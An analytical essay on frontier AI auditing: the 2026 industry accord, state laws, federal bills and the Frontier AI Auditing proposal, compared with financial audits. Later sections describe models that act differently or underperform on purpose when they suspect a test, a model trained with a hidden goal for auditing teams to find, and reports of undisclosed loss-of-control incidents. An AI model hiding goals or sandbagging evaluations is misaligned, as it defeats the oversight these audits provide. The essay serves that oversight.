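On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text states that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

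In December, the companies and a White House task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. The task force's chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who replaced the whole PCAOB board in 2017 when he was SEC chair. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

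The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they need to have any standards to be audited against. They will write those standards themselves, and will also choose and pay the auditor. The accord reproduces much of sections 301 and 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley but has no counterpart to PCAOB inspections. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. It's a fair question, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements.

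### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI laws with largely the same definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

| Rules | Outside audit and independence | Oversight | Size threshold | Whistleblowers |
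|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No audit, but large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Attorney general enforces the law against developers | Training above 10²⁶ computing operations, with most duties only above $500 million of revenue | No retaliation, a right to sue, and anonymous internal reporting at large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No audit | State regulators oversee developers | Much the same as California's | No special AI protection, so general labor law applies |
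| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Annual audit from 2028, with no financial interest between auditor and developer | Attorney general enforces the law, with no equivalent of the PCAOB | Audit only above $500 million of revenue | No retaliation or silencing contracts, and anonymous internal reporting at large developers |
| EU code of practice | Independent outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for cases where no qualified evaluator is available | The EU's AI Office oversees developers | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, generally above 10²⁵ operations | No retaliation, plus the EU's general whistleblower law |

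Illinois's governor signed SB 315, a frontier AI law, on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The first audits are due from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after a developer becomes large enough to require one, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

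The ban on financial interests plainly covers shares, but it can't cover the audit fee, because the developer hires the auditor. It is less clear whether the ban would stop an auditor from selling the developer advice on its safety procedures. Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with that problem by listing the banned services.

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and lets investors judge them. The audit in SB 315 checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework. A developer can follow a poor framework perfectly, so the audit has the same weakness as the SEC's examinations of rating agencies. California's legislators also considered annual audits, starting in 2030, but removed them before passing SB 53.

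The whistleblower provisions resemble the protections in Sarbanes-Oxley more than the rewards in Dodd-Frank. None of the four sets of rules includes payments to employees for tips, although research on SEC and False Claims Act rewards suggests that rewards bring out information that protection alone does not.

### The federal bills

Congress had three serious proposals before it in early December, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would do the testing:

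- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act also relies on independent organizations but requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to standards that the government sets. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

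None would override stronger state laws. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A June draft covered developers with more than $50 million in revenue, a tenth of the states' threshold for large developers (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). It also had a subtitle on independent verification and whistleblower protections.

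Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, who supported the July bill, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The accountability matters more than the competition. If developers choose their verifiers, competition could reward the most lenient one, as rating shopping did, and it may take years for real-world outcomes to show which verifiers were careless.

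### The plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Miles Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal for AI audits. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs an institute that promotes such audits, and some of his coauthors work for organizations that test AI systems or would benefit from a market for audits. The paper defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its practices against relevant standards, using "deep, secure access to non-public information".

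Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by a model, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a dangerous model can do damage even if it is never sold. California's and New York's laws cover deliberate misuse and unintended behavior only in part and leave out social harms.

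The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more nonpublic information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
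| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and checks more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Labeling audits by level could keep readers from expecting more of an audit than it provides, as many investors do with financial audits. WorldCom's staff altered documents before giving them to Andersen, and only an AAL-4 audit is meant to rule out that kind of deception.

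To make auditors more independent, the paper recommends disclosing financial ties between auditors and developers, and waiting periods for people who move between the two in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. The paper also calls urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, but doesn't choose one. A nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

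The paper uses financial auditing as a model because auditing shows that outsiders can review a company's confidential information and publish conclusions that others rely on, and can check specific claims together with the controls behind them. The paper also warns about conflicts of interest and auditors who follow procedures but miss the larger problem. It cites Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

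That description fits Andersen poorly, because Enron's $52 million in fees was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, although it mattered much more to the Houston office and its partners. An AI auditor with only a few possible clients would fit the description much better.

### Objections to mandatory private audits

Some critics object to using private auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Brundage and colleagues reply that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that private auditors prevent power over AI from concentrating in one institution. The PCAOB's troubles lend some support to the concern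 about concentrated power, since its leaders have tended to change with each administration. But a PCAOB-style body overseeing private AI auditors would face the same risk.

Others object to compulsion. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the September accord as a largely positive step toward self-regulation. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator under White House control but wants independent bodies to set standards and audit against them. By contrast, ARI (2026) and other groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

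Compliance cost, the main complaint about section 404, is a weaker objection to AI audits. Suppose an AI audit cost $5 million a year, many times what attestation adds to a typical newly covered company's audit fee. That would be 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. Security is a better reason for caution, because each auditor with deep access is another person who could leak a model or be targeted by hackers. The KPMG case showed that people pass on confidential lists for professional advantage.

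A third objection is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, so a law that required a particular test could lock in a bad one. The PCAOB made a similar mistake with its first standard for control audits, and auditors spent three years testing minor controls before the board replaced it.

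### Standards that do not exist yet

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that somebody else wrote. Those rules determine, for example, whether WorldCom could book line fees as an investment. AI auditors have no such rules for deciding how much help with a biological weapon is too much for a model to give, or how many tests are enough to show that it won't give that much.

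Illinois borrows the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" from financial auditors, who have had decades to develop theirs. An AI auditor can use existing standards to plan the work, gather evidence and keep records, but those standards don't define what makes a model safe.

The financial evidence applies best to questions of procedure. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether somebody with authority reviewed the results, and whether the company released the model despite a failed test. These procedures resemble the controls that section 404 covers. Under that section, auditors do not warn of most serious accounting problems before they occur, so expectations for AI audits should be modest.

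### A handful of clients

DeAngelo expected large audit firms to resist pressure because they would lose fees from many other clients if they were caught covering for one. An AI auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its revenue when one leaves. If the other four found out that it had been lenient, it would lose their business only if they wanted a strict auditor, and AI developers may not want one.

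With so few developers, an inspector of AI auditors could review every audit, unlike the PCAOB, so there would be no secret list of selected audits to steal. A regulator could also assign auditors to all the developers, as the Gujarat researchers did for factories, without building a large bureaucracy. But there may be too few qualified auditors for assignment to make much difference, especially if a firm can't audit a developer that it also advises.

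### Products that change before the report arrives

An annual audit suits accounts because a company's results for 2025 don't change in 2026 unless someone finds an error. AI developers replace and adjust their models frequently. If a developer releases a new main model every three months and an auditor needs two months after each release to examine it, each report is current for only a month.

Audits of a company's procedures go out of date more slowly. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic reviews for governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring for things that change daily. They also suggest that each audit conclusion list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them no longer holds. Financial auditing offers little evidence on conclusions that lapse this way, because an opinion on internal controls applies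 to the last day of the fiscal year and then stands for twelve months, whatever the company does in the meantime.

### No equivalent of a restatement

A developer's statement that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe is closer to a credit rating than to published accounts, which a restatement can show to be wrong. It is a forecast about rare events, and even a careless forecast of this kind can look right for years. If the developer claimed a risk of 0.5% a year and the true risk were 5%, there would still be about an 86% chance (0.95³) of no catastrophe in the first three years.

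Incident reports are the nearest substitute. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But someone has to notice the incident first, and in its letter, ARI accuses companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. More reports could mean more accidents or better detection, and the same ambiguity applies to an increase in reported control weaknesses.

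Narrower claims are easier to check. If a developer says that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests, another team can run the same requests on a saved copy of the model. The engineering colleges in Gujarat did something similar when they remeasured the same chimneys, but nobody can check a AAA rating this way. The check works only if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, the requests and the logs. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, criticized the July version of the FRONTIER Act on this point, arguing that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

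### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Companies have always known when the auditors were coming, and WorldCom hid its ledger from them, but a ledger entry doesn't change depending on who reads it.

Some models' written reasoning has included statements that they might be in a test. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable models to be more likely to underperform on purpose. Reading a model's reasoning can help evaluators notice this, but the reasoning does not always include what led to the answer.

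A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model would do something seriously wrong in 2% of realistic situations, but never when it suspects a test, and that it suspects one 96% of the time. The evaluators run 1,000 tests. The chance that they see nothing wrong is:

(1 − 0.04 × 0.02)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

If the model never suspected anything, the chance of a clean result from 1,000 tests would be 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 600 million. Such a result would then be overwhelming evidence, whereas in the other case it would be close to a coin toss.

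The example is a worst case, because a model that mentions the possibility of a test may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Evaluators can try to measure how much suspicion changes behavior by making tests more realistic or by examining the model's internals. This problem is the strongest reason not to treat an AI safety test as equivalent to an audited figure, and the research on auditors and rating agencies doesn't help much with it.

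### Judging a regime by five audits a year

Suppose five developers each have one audit a year. Before a reform, auditors find serious failings at four of them. Afterward they find serious failings at one. This would look like a triumph, but it could easily be luck. If the reform made no difference and the five failings were spread at random over the ten audits, the chance of at least four falling in the first year is:

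p = [C(5,4) × C(5,1) + C(5,5) × C(5,0)] / C(10,5) = (25 + 1) / 252 ≈ 0.10

C(5,4) is the number of ways to choose four audits out of five. The calculation is a one-sided Fisher exact test, which gives a probability of about 1 in 10. By the same test, luck was a poor explanation for EY's improvement, because inspectors had looked at 64 audits in each year.

The test treats the ten audits as independent, but they involve the same five companies. A test that compares each company's two audits gives no stronger evidence of improvement. If three companies went from failing to passing and none went the other way, the chance of that pattern is (1/2)³, or about 0.13, assuming changes in either direction are equally likely.

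Even a very effective reform would often go undetected. With five audits in each year, the Fisher test would reach the usual 5% threshold only if the number with a serious failing fell from five to one or zero, or from four to zero. If a reform cut the true chance of a serious failing from 80% to 20%, the probability of one of those results would be about 38%.

Collecting more data helps less than it seems to. Auditors could check 30 controls at each developer, which gives 150 results a year. But a company with one bad control probably has others. If results within a company have a correlation of 0.3, the 150 checks carry about as much information as:

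150 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) ≈ 15 independent checks

Researchers could also combine several years. A fall from 12 failings in three years to 3 in the next three would have a p-value of about 0.001 by the same method. But by then the models, the tests and probably some of the companies would have changed, and researchers would have no group of developers unaffected by the reform for comparison.

A regulator can't tell from a few years of audit findings whether AI audits are working, partly because fewer findings may mean weaker auditors. A single finding can still be very useful to the developer that has to fix it. Giving auditors test cases with known answers is a better way to learn whether they find existing flaws.

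In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, failed. Most outside evaluators still get only that level of access. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a discovery rate, but because the researchers had planted the goal, they could check whether each team had found it.
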